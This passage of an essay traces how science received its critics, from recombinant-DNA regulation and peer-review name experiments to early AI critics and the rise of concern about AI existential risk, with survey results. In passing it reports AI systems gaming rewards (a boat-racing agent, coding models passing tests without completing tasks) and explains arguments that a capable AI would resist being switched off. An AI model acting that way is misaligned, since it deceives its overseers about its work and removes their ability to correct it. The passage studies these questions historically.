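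Unlike these critics, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had legal power over laboratories. When Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA in 1976, opponents on its faculty, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, took their concerns to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. The council held crowded hearings, halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, most of whom had no training in biology. Many scientists expected a bad outcome.

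The board spent several months questioning both sides. In January 1977 it recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions and a local committee to oversee them. The council wrote these recommendations into law the next month. The non-scientists reached nearly the same view as the scientists at Asilomar, but they added outside oversight, which Asilomar had not included.

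Later research suggested that the Berg letter and its critics had both overestimated the danger. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* turned out to survive poorly in people, and the NIH began to relax its rules in 1979. The experiments that the letter put on hold have caused no known outbreak. Watson, who had signed the letter, soon decided that it had been a mistake.

Berg and Chargaff were both distinguished scientists, and Berg had little more evidence of harm in 1974 than Chargaff did two years later. But they asked for very different things. Berg proposed a pause, after which biologists would set the rules, while Chargaff doubted that biologists should be doing such work at all. Szilard's petition and Gofman's testimony also fit this pattern, but so few cases can only suggest it.

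### The same paper under two names

These episodes can't isolate the effect of a critic's fame. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured that effect by sending reviewers one finance paper under different names. Its real authors were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so differences in the reviews could not be due to the institution.

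The editor of a real journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. For the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and reviewers who accepted then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. They sent back 313 reports:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |
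| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |

Smith's name also made reviewers more likely to agree that the paper's data supported its conclusions, even though they all had the same data. A busy reader might reasonably use an author's record to decide what to read, but these reviewers had agreed to judge the paper itself.

In a separate comparison, 38.5 percent of the researchers who replied agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 percent when it named nobody and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two could easily be chance, so an unknown name did not reliably make researchers less willing to review the paper, although it did make them less willing to believe it.

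Inoua and Smith were both economists, so this effect came from status rather than membership. However, the experiment used only one paper and one pair of names, and reviewers may have inferred more than fame from the names, such as ethnic background. Huber and colleagues also found that people who agreed to review the paper knowing it was Inoua's judged it less harshly than those who found out later, which offset part of his disadvantage.

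Membership may also affect how work is received. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 leading computer science conferences, some of which hid authors' names from reviewers. Across 21,535 articles, people who had not published at a conference before had a smaller share of the papers where reviewers could see names. The comparison was not an experiment, though, and newcomers may prefer to submit to conferences that hide names.

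### When a leading scientist dies

Critics can also decide that giving a warning is not worth the trouble, which leaves no reception to study. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found a way to detect something similar. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They then tracked publications in the 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked and compared them with publications in 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

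After a star scientist died, former collaborators published about 21 percent less in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published about 9 percent more. The newcomers' work was unusually influential, and may have been unusually good. The number of their papers among the most-cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

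Most of the subfield's growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in it before, though Azoulay and colleagues had expected the star's competitors within the subfield to take over. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central problems but drew on newer research from elsewhere, and they seldom cited the subfield's own literature. Their papers mostly added new ideas without displacing the old ones.

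The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away deliberately. Only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals. Outsiders may just have thought that challenging a star was a poor use of their time. Publications by non-collaborators rose by about 13 percent in subfields that had lost one of the more highly cited stars. In subfields that had lost a less cited star, they rose by 4 percent, an increase that could be chance.

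A star's colleagues could also affect what happened to a subfield after the star died. Outsiders entered less where researchers mostly worked with one another or shared a narrow set of ideas, and subfields where several of the star's collaborators had sat on grant panels showed no sign of growth. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because the subfields differed in other ways and many of the gaps between them were not statistically significant.

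The outsiders in this study were working scientists, many of them established in other fields, who stayed away despite their credentials. A danger that only such people would notice could go unmentioned for years, and the field's leaders might take the silence for agreement. But publishing a paper differs from giving a warning, and Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their results to sciences that are organised differently, such as particle physics, where the equipment is so expensive that a few large teams dominate. Research on the most capable AI models is closer to particle physics than to a biology department full of small laboratories.

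## How did AI researchers receive their first critics?

AI researchers rejected most of what their first prominent critics said, including criticism from a colleague. Norbert Wiener, Hubert Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum all taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a leading centre of AI research, but only Weizenbaum worked in the field. James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician with no background in AI, had the most immediate effect because the council that funded the research had asked for his opinion.

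### Wiener and the bottle factory

Wiener was an eminent mathematician who had founded a field close to AI called cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The AI researcher John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, later wrote that he had done so partly to escape association with cybernetics. He wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Time magazine once reported that some of Wiener's detractors thought his interests ranged too widely.

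Wiener set out his warning in a lecture in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). His example was an IBM program that played checkers. It chose moves by weighing factors such as the number of pieces each side had, and it adjusted the weights by checking which ones had gone with winning in past games. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that a machine could escape its maker's full control without being more intelligent than its maker.

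He thought speed made this dangerous. A patient with healthy muscles still can't stand if his nerves don't signal where his legs are. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not learn in time that he needs to use it.

The instructions have to be right before the machine starts. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned from war games when to launch missiles might win on points but destroy the country if the rules of the game left out what the country really wanted. Wiener said people should make sure that a machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

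Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in the same journal that September. He said that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them by rules the programmer had specified. Wiener had dismissed this view as a popular misconception, but Samuel knew the program better than anyone. Two years later, Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

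Samuel's point about will doesn't answer the example of the bottle factory, which ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. Samuel also made an exception for large neural networks, programs made of many simple units whose connections change during training. He allowed that these might behave unpredictably and so be dangerous. The largest networks of 1960 were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, and he thought practical ones would need a much closer look than he or Wiener had given them. His reassurance therefore doesn't cover today's frontier models, which are neural networks.

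Wiener's argument about misstated purposes has held up well. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by trying to score points. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing the race. Developers still face this problem in 2026, for example when a coding model passes the tests without completing the task.

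Researchers paid little attention to such warnings at the time, according to *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field. Journalists paid more attention, and Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes the headlines that followed Wiener's lecture. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he told an interviewer that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". Much later, *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI risks, credited him with tracing the danger to the difficulty of specifying what people want, which became central to arguments about existential risk.

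Wiener's predictions about work were less accurate, or at least much too early. In an essay that The New York Times commissioned in 1949 and then rejected, he predicted factories with almost no employees and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty".

### Dreyfus and the chess program

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy and had never worked in AI, but his brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that hired Hubert as a consultant in 1964. Paul Armer, who had arranged the hiring, expected an impartial assessment and received a paper attacking the foundations of the field. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer delayed the paper but eventually decided that he shouldn't withhold it just because he disliked its conclusion.

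In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) began by reviewing the field's record. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues. US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, but programs still could not reliably use context to choose the right translation of a word.

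Dreyfus saw the same pattern throughout the field, with early success on easy cases followed by stagnation. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

He explained the pattern by saying that people rely on three abilities that digital computers lack:

- Fringe consciousness, a background awareness that directs attention. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended without checking every piece in turn, and only then starts working through possible moves.
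- Telling what is essential from what is not. A program can plan a solution only if it knows which features of the problem matter. If the programmer doesn't tell it, it needs another program to work that out, and that program faces the same difficulty.
- Tolerance of ambiguity. The meaning of a word depends on its context, which consists of other words. People can leave all of them a little vague while they read, but Dreyfus thought a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any.

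He then sorted intelligent activities into four types by how much they depend on these abilities:

| Type of activity | Some of Dreyfus's examples | What he thought digital computers could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Associative | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Could manage it |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Could manage it |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs that no routine method can find | Could manage only a small part |
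| Non-formal | Riddles, translation that depends on context, recognising distorted patterns | Could not do it |

He argued that significant progress on the last two types would need "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only known example was the brain. In the meantime, he recommended that people and computers work together. For instance, a chess player could pick out the interesting part of the board and leave a machine to calculate the moves.

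Seymour Papert, a mathematician in MIT's AI group, wrote a long reply titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He said that Dreyfus's "facts are almost always wrong" and that Dreyfus understood programming so poorly that he called programs impossible when a beginner could write them. Papert also defended Simon, whom Dreyfus had accused of making misleading claims about chess. Papert said he was objecting to the quality of Dreyfus's arguments and did not care whether Dreyfus believed that machines would play chess.

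Some of Papert's objections to Dreyfus were good. Dreyfus had argued that a machine betting on horses would have to ignore some factors that might matter, such as whether a horse was allergic to goldenrod, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert pointed out that people ignore such factors too.

Papert also thought the difference between chess and checkers was one of quantity. He took 30 legal moves as typical of a chess position and 7 as typical of checkers, so a program that looks six moves ahead would have to consider about 729 million sequences in chess (30⁶) and about 118,000 in checkers (7⁶). The difference is huge, but a faster computer or a better way of discarding bad moves can reduce it. Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where the small machines of the 1950s had failed, a question that Dreyfus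 had not considered.

By then Dreyfus had lost a game of chess to Mac Hack, a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Papert wrote that he had arranged the game, but according to Greenblatt's recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki, a colleague called Sussman brought Dreyfus over. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves beside Dreyfus's statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

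Dreyfus complained that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. His original sentence supports this, since in it he also noted that Simon's deadline was still two years away. But his description may have been wrong too, because the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* says an earlier MIT program could beat amateurs by 1962.

The game was weak evidence of the program's strength. Greenblatt thought Dreyfus was not a particularly good player, according to CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of technology. Simon called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers". It was still embarrassing for Dreyfus, who had made much of a ten-year-old's victory over a chess program.

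Dreyfus later said that his colleagues in AI did not dare be seen having lunch with him. Weizenbaum disagreed with his arguments but made a point of eating with him, because he thought the others were treating him badly. Dreyfus did not lose his post because of the isolation, since he already had tenure when he left for Berkeley in 1968, according to the biographical article *Hubert Dreyfus*.

Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of his day. The leading approach, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus later described it, treated intelligence as manipulating symbols by formal rules, and decades of work on it never gave computers common sense. Simon's chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

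Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers, which can now do every type of activity in his table. They translate in context, recognise faces and, by 2026, have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Much of this progress came from neural networks. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wondered whether anyone could design a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and both men thought this might need a new kind of machine. Neural networks fit Shannon's description quite well, but they run on ordinary digital chips.

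Language models also show a way around the problem of words and context. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers and adjusts the lists in many small steps, using other words in the text each time, so it never has to work out one word's meaning completely before it starts on the next.

Dreyfus's description of how people play chess has proved more accurate than his conclusion about chess. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to pick out promising moves and then searched the moves that might follow, much as Dreyfus said people do. But it needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1965, so Papert's question about larger computers was a better guide to what would happen than Dreyfus's conclusion.

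### Weizenbaum and the judge

In the mid-1960s, Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it could ask how long they had been unhappy. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* repeats his story that his secretary, trying the program for the first time, asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. He was disturbed that people would confide in a program that understood nothing, and that some psychiatrists wanted to use such programs for therapy.

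In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers two kinds of task, even if computers could do them. The first kind depends on respect, understanding or love between people, as psychotherapy does. The second kind has irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, though he allowed exceptions for a pressing need that nothing else could meet. He put automatic speech recognition in the second group, partly because governments could use it to monitor telephone calls.

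His reason was that people learn what matters to others by living a human life. MIT News quotes him as writing that "certainly no computer" could be made to "confront genuine human problems in human terms". He concluded that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* in *An Unreasonable Book* (1976). Weizenbaum's book criticized McCarthy for having asked him what a judge knows that people could not tell a computer, and said that merely asking this was a "monstrous obscenity". McCarthy stood by the question, provided that it meant what people could *eventually* tell a computer.

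John McCarthy called Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* "moralistic and incoherent". He complained that Weizenbaum suggested computers could not reason usefully about human affairs but refused to name a specific task they could never do. He compared the objection to computer therapists with old religious objections to dissecting the human body. He worried most about who would enforce Weizenbaum's morality. "When moralizing is both vehement and vague, it invites authoritarian abuse", he wrote, and he feared that officials would use a word like "obscene" to stop any research they disliked.

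McCarthy was right that the book mixed two claims, that computers cannot do these jobs well and that they should not do them at all. The first claim is much weaker now that models can draft legal judgments and hold conversations many people find comforting. The second does not depend on how good the models are. A defendant might reasonably want a person to be answerable for a prison sentence even if a computer's sentences were more consistent.

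Lawmakers have since stated this objection more precisely than Weizenbaum did. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that help judges as high-risk, and says in its preamble that the final decision must remain with people.

Weizenbaum's judgement on speech recognition looks partly wrong. The technology makes surveillance cheaper, as he feared, but it also lets deaf people read telephone calls as captions. He was right about ELIZA, though. Many people now confide in chatbots, which are far more convincing than his program.

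### Lighthill and the research council

Lighthill held the Cambridge professorship that had once been Isaac Newton's. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, wanted an outsider's view of AI. It published his report in 1973 with replies from several researchers.

James Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He approved of automating particular industrial tasks and of using computers to study the brain. He was much less impressed by the work meant to connect the two, which included building general-purpose robots. He thought no part of the field had produced the major impact researchers had promised.

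Lighthill blamed much of this on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. In Papert's chess example, each extra move a program looks ahead multiplies the work by 30. A method that succeeds on a small demonstration can therefore fail on a realistic problem. Lighthill also speculated that men might build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth, which probably did not help his reception.

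AI researchers already knew about the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy and Donald Michie, who led the robot research at Edinburgh, debated Lighthill on BBC television in 1973. In a review the next year, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's three categories left out what he considered the field's main scientific work, the study of problem solving in general, independent of any application and of how brains do it.

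Persuading these researchers would have made little difference to their grants, because the council decided those. The council reduced its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities until a government programme restored large-scale funding in 1983. The council was already uneasy about the cost of the Edinburgh robots and quarrels among the researchers there, so Lighthill's report may have given it a justification for cuts it was already inclined to make.

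Like Dreyfus, Lighthill identified a real weakness in the methods of the time but was too pessimistic about their replacements. Neural networks made the combinatorial explosion more manageable by learning which possibilities to ignore. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was a doctoral student at Edinburgh in the 1970s. He moved to the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain.

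### Did membership protect Weizenbaum?

Being an insider protected Weizenbaum's job and technical reputation, but not his standing among his colleagues. He remained a professor at MIT until he retired in 1988. Yet IEEE Computer Society's *Joseph Weizenbaum* says he was outside the mainstream of AI in the 1970s because of his views on the limits of computing and because he accused colleagues of overselling their work. In a later exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that, as a member of the MIT community, he lived among "the partisans of technology."

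Papert could dismiss Dreyfus as someone who barely understood the language of computing, but nobody could plausibly say that about Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA. McCarthy instead attacked Weizenbaum's reasoning and politics.

In experiments on group criticism, members tended to lose their advantage over outside critics when they broke the group's norms or criticised it in front of outsiders. Weizenbaum had done both by calling a colleague's question obscene in a book for general readers, so much of the reaction is consistent with those findings. Anger at the insult would explain it just as well.

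Moral and technical criticism drew different kinds of reply. Papert could answer Dreyfus's technical criticism with calculations and a chess game that anyone could check. Weizenbaum's criticism was moral, and no experiment could show whether a computer ought to act as a judge, so McCarthy argued about what would happen to research if people like Weizenbaum had their way. Papert was at least as scathing as McCarthy, so moral criticism did not clearly get the more hostile reply.

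Personal accusations may explain the hostility better. Dreyfus's paper was mostly technical, but it also suggested that Simon had misled the public, and Papert wrote of his "outrage" at that charge. Wiener accused no researcher in his openly moral warning, and Samuel disagreed with him bluntly but not abusively.

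## Did AI researchers take existential risk more seriously once insiders argued for it?

AI researchers began to treat existential risk as a respectable subject after several of their best-known colleagues argued that it deserved attention, mostly between 2014 and 2023. Their estimates of how likely it is seem to have changed much less. AI also improved greatly in those years, so it is hard to tell how much the arguments mattered.

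### The first advocates

Insiders had raised the possibility early. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "intelligence explosion" in which each machine designs a better one. Neither made the danger his life's work, and most of the people who later did came from outside the field.

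Eliezer Yudkowsky never attended high school or university. In 2000 he co-founded a small institute to build a superintelligence, but within a few years he decided that one would probably kill everyone unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. He argued that nearly any goal gives a capable machine reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, an idea now called instrumental convergence. Such a machine would not need to hate people to kill them, because, as he wrote in a 2008 essay, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

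Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had the academic standing that Yudkowsky lacked, though not in computer science. His best-known example is a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Müller and Bostrom wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that some people still ignored such concerns or considered them science fiction.

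Many leading AI researchers were among the sceptics. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, set up a panel on AI's long-term future. Its members met at Asilomar in February 2009 and were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They wanted more research on how to predict the behaviour of complex systems, but they also suggested explaining to the public why scientists were comfortable, as if the worry were mainly a misunderstanding among outsiders.

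The panel's scepticism was easier to defend in 2009 than it would be now, because programs then could not reliably recognise everyday objects in photographs.

Stuart Russell, the textbook author, was the most prominent early insider to disagree in public. His short 2014 essay *Of Myths and Moonshine* described the danger as a problem in optimisation, which means finding the settings that give the highest score. If the score depends on only some of the things people care about, the system will often push the others to extremes. For example, a self-driving car scored only on arriving quickly could take bends fast enough to injure its passengers. Norbert Wiener had made much the same argument in 1960 with his example of a bottle factory, but Russell framed it in terms of optimisation, which his colleagues used every day.

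Russell's title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine." Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk non-profit, published an open letter after a conference that had brought Bostrom and other outsiders together with leading AI researchers. Thousands of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction, though an attached list of research priorities included loss of control, alongside unemployment and the law on self-driving cars. People could therefore sign without accepting Bostrom's view, but their signatures made the subject safer to work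 on. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

### How a philosophical worry became a machine-learning problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five problems for machine-learning researchers to work on. The team came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and included Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt.

One of the problems was how to avoid harmful side effects. Suppose that a robot earns a reward for carrying a box across a room, and that a vase stands on the shortest route. The reward does not mention the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A programmer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but a real room contains far too many things to list. Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty for changing the environment:

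*total reward = reward for the task − λ × change caused by the robot*

Here λ (lambda) sets how much the change matters. If delivering the box earns 10 points and walking around the vase loses 1, the robot gets 10 for the direct route and 9 for the detour, so it breaks the vase. If breaking the vase also incurs a penalty of 5, the direct route earns only 5 and the robot takes the detour.

The hard part is defining the change. If the programmer compares the room with how it looked at the start, the robot has a reason to stop people from moving things. A better comparison is with how the room would have looked if the robot had stood still. Even then, someone has to decide which differences matter, since the robot also stirs up the air.

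This machine is a small-scale version of Bostrom's paperclip machine, because both destroy things their goals leave out. But a researcher can simulate a room, try a penalty for damage and measure how many vases survive. Amodei and colleagues mentioned the extreme scenarios only briefly, and said that raising them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions".

The restatement dealt with clumsy robots that anyone can switch off, and left out Yudkowsky and Bostrom's main concern, a machine that could prevent people from switching it off. A researcher could therefore spend years on side effects without believing that AI might cause extinction. That probably helped to recruit people, but it also makes the growth of safety research weak evidence that researchers accepted the argument about extinction.

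### Hinton, Bengio and a one-sentence statement

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and told The New York Times that he wanted to speak about AI's dangers without having to consider how this affected the company. He had known the argument since at least 2015, when a reporter for The New Yorker heard him discuss superintelligence with Bostrom. Hinton was pessimistic then about what governments would do with superintelligence, but did not expect it before 2070.

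Hinton had since changed his mind about the timing. Language models had become surprisingly good, and he had concluded that digital minds have an advantage over brains. A thousand copies of a model can each train on different material and then pool the changes to their connections, so every copy gains what the others learned. People can share knowledge only by slower means such as talking.

Bengio also knew the argument before he acted on it. In 2019 he recommended Russell's book on the subject, *Human Compatible*, as "essential reading", but he turned his research toward safety only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might take only a few years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes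 him as giving a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" in 2023.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which also included Dario Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement was one sentence long and gave no probability or date, so there was little in it to object to. It also proposed no policy, whereas an open letter two months earlier had asked labs to pause.

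After the statement, nobody could reasonably deny that some serious AI researchers worried about extinction, but the statement could not show how many did, because researchers who disagreed had no opposing statement to sign.

### Testing the messenger

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed several introductions to the risks of advanced AI to 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was. They preferred texts written for, and mostly by, machine-learning researchers. Blog posts by Steinhardt did best. Essays by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at a charitable funder, and Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, did worst, although people already worried about AI tended to admire both. In written comments, some said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked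 philosophical approaches.

The texts differed in almost every other way too, so what looks like a preference for insiders may have other causes. Steinhardt's posts were more technical than Carlsmith's essay and drew on existing systems. They also barely mentioned existential risk, so readers may have found less to disagree with. Two other results suggest that being an insider was not decisive. A talk by Gates, who was not a machine-learning researcher, was among the favourites, although the raters may have known that Gates was running the study. Russell, the most eminent insider on the list, finished behind both Gates and Steinhardt.

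To isolate the author's effect, researchers would have to give everyone the same text and change only the name on it, as Huber and colleagues did with the finance paper. They would also need far more than 28 people.

Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers earlier that year, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two of the conferences. Each heard the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will try to avoid being shut down. The researchers were split on both. Those who disagreed often said that developers would solve these problems in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch them. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment.

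Five or six months later, 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. This suggests that outsiders can make up for not being insiders through long private conversations, but there was no comparison group, and the researchers were reporting their own change of mind to the team that had interviewed them. A "lasting effect" also need not mean more concern.

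Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to an experiment by randomly assigning one of four readings to each of 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. One was an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, another was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and a third was a news article that did not mention extinction. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but none of the readings clearly changed their beliefs. Only 87 people, or about 22 per reading, reached the questions that followed, so the survey could have missed a small or moderate effect.

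The survey also found that many of these experts knew little about the arguments. Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Even so, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent thought people generally overstated those risks. Some must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because someone can think a danger is exaggerated but still worth a few researchers' time.

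Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15 percent thought people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But researchers who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and about a tenth of the sample worked on it for a living. The relationship was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

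### Why the surveys seem to contradict each other

Two large surveys appear to support opposite answers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median prediction was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

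The following summer, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers for University College London (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Three percent named existential risk, compared with 11 percent who named malicious use and 9 percent who named misinformation.

These results are compatible, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3 percent figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists separate categories for alignment and control, with another 4 percent, and advanced AI, with 2 percent.

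Each team has criticised the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, points out in its *FAQ* that the survey's response rate was 15 percent, while the London survey's was about 4 percent. The London team reports 7.6 percent, but that figure counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

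Other researchers suspected that the 2023 survey had attracted people who were already worried, or had prompted respondents to think about extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, said he had declined to take part because many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task.

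AI Impacts has a good answer to the first suspicion. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, and people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of 5 percent. That last result is less reassuring about the quality of the estimates, since someone who has barely considered a question may pick 5 percent because it sounds small.

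Estimates also depend on the threshold for a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the latest round of a repeated survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The same panel put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by then at 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly.

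*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a threshold between those two, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its 272 experts thought 18 of 24 types of risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of reaching that threshold by 2030.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an event on the subject at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median answer before the event began was between 40 and 60 percent.

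| Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI authors, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Chance of extinction or a similar loss of power | Median 5% |
| AI authors, 2024 (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Their single greatest worry | 3% named existential risk |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
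| Audience at a Harvard event (*Views on AI Existential Risk*) | Chance of extinction or a similar loss of power | Median 40–60% |

None of these rows can be compared with another to show a trend. Only surveys that repeat a question can do that.

### Did AI progress change their minds instead?

AI Impacts ran its survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2023. So the typical researcher's estimate was much the same before Hinton and Bengio spoke out as it was five months after the extinction statement.

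Other answers did change. In 2016, 49 percent of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. That share rose to 69 percent in 2022 and was about 70 percent in 2023. Nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT and before Hinton left Google, so neither event can explain it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the research that followed might explain it, but so might the rapid improvement in AI over the same period.

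Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers moved their forecast of when machines will outperform people at every task from 2060 to 2047. Their median estimate of existential risk did not change over that year, even though ChatGPT and the most famous insider warnings both appeared during it. A median can stay the same while individual answers change, especially when many people choose round numbers, but the lack of movement makes it hard to believe that the warnings won over the field.

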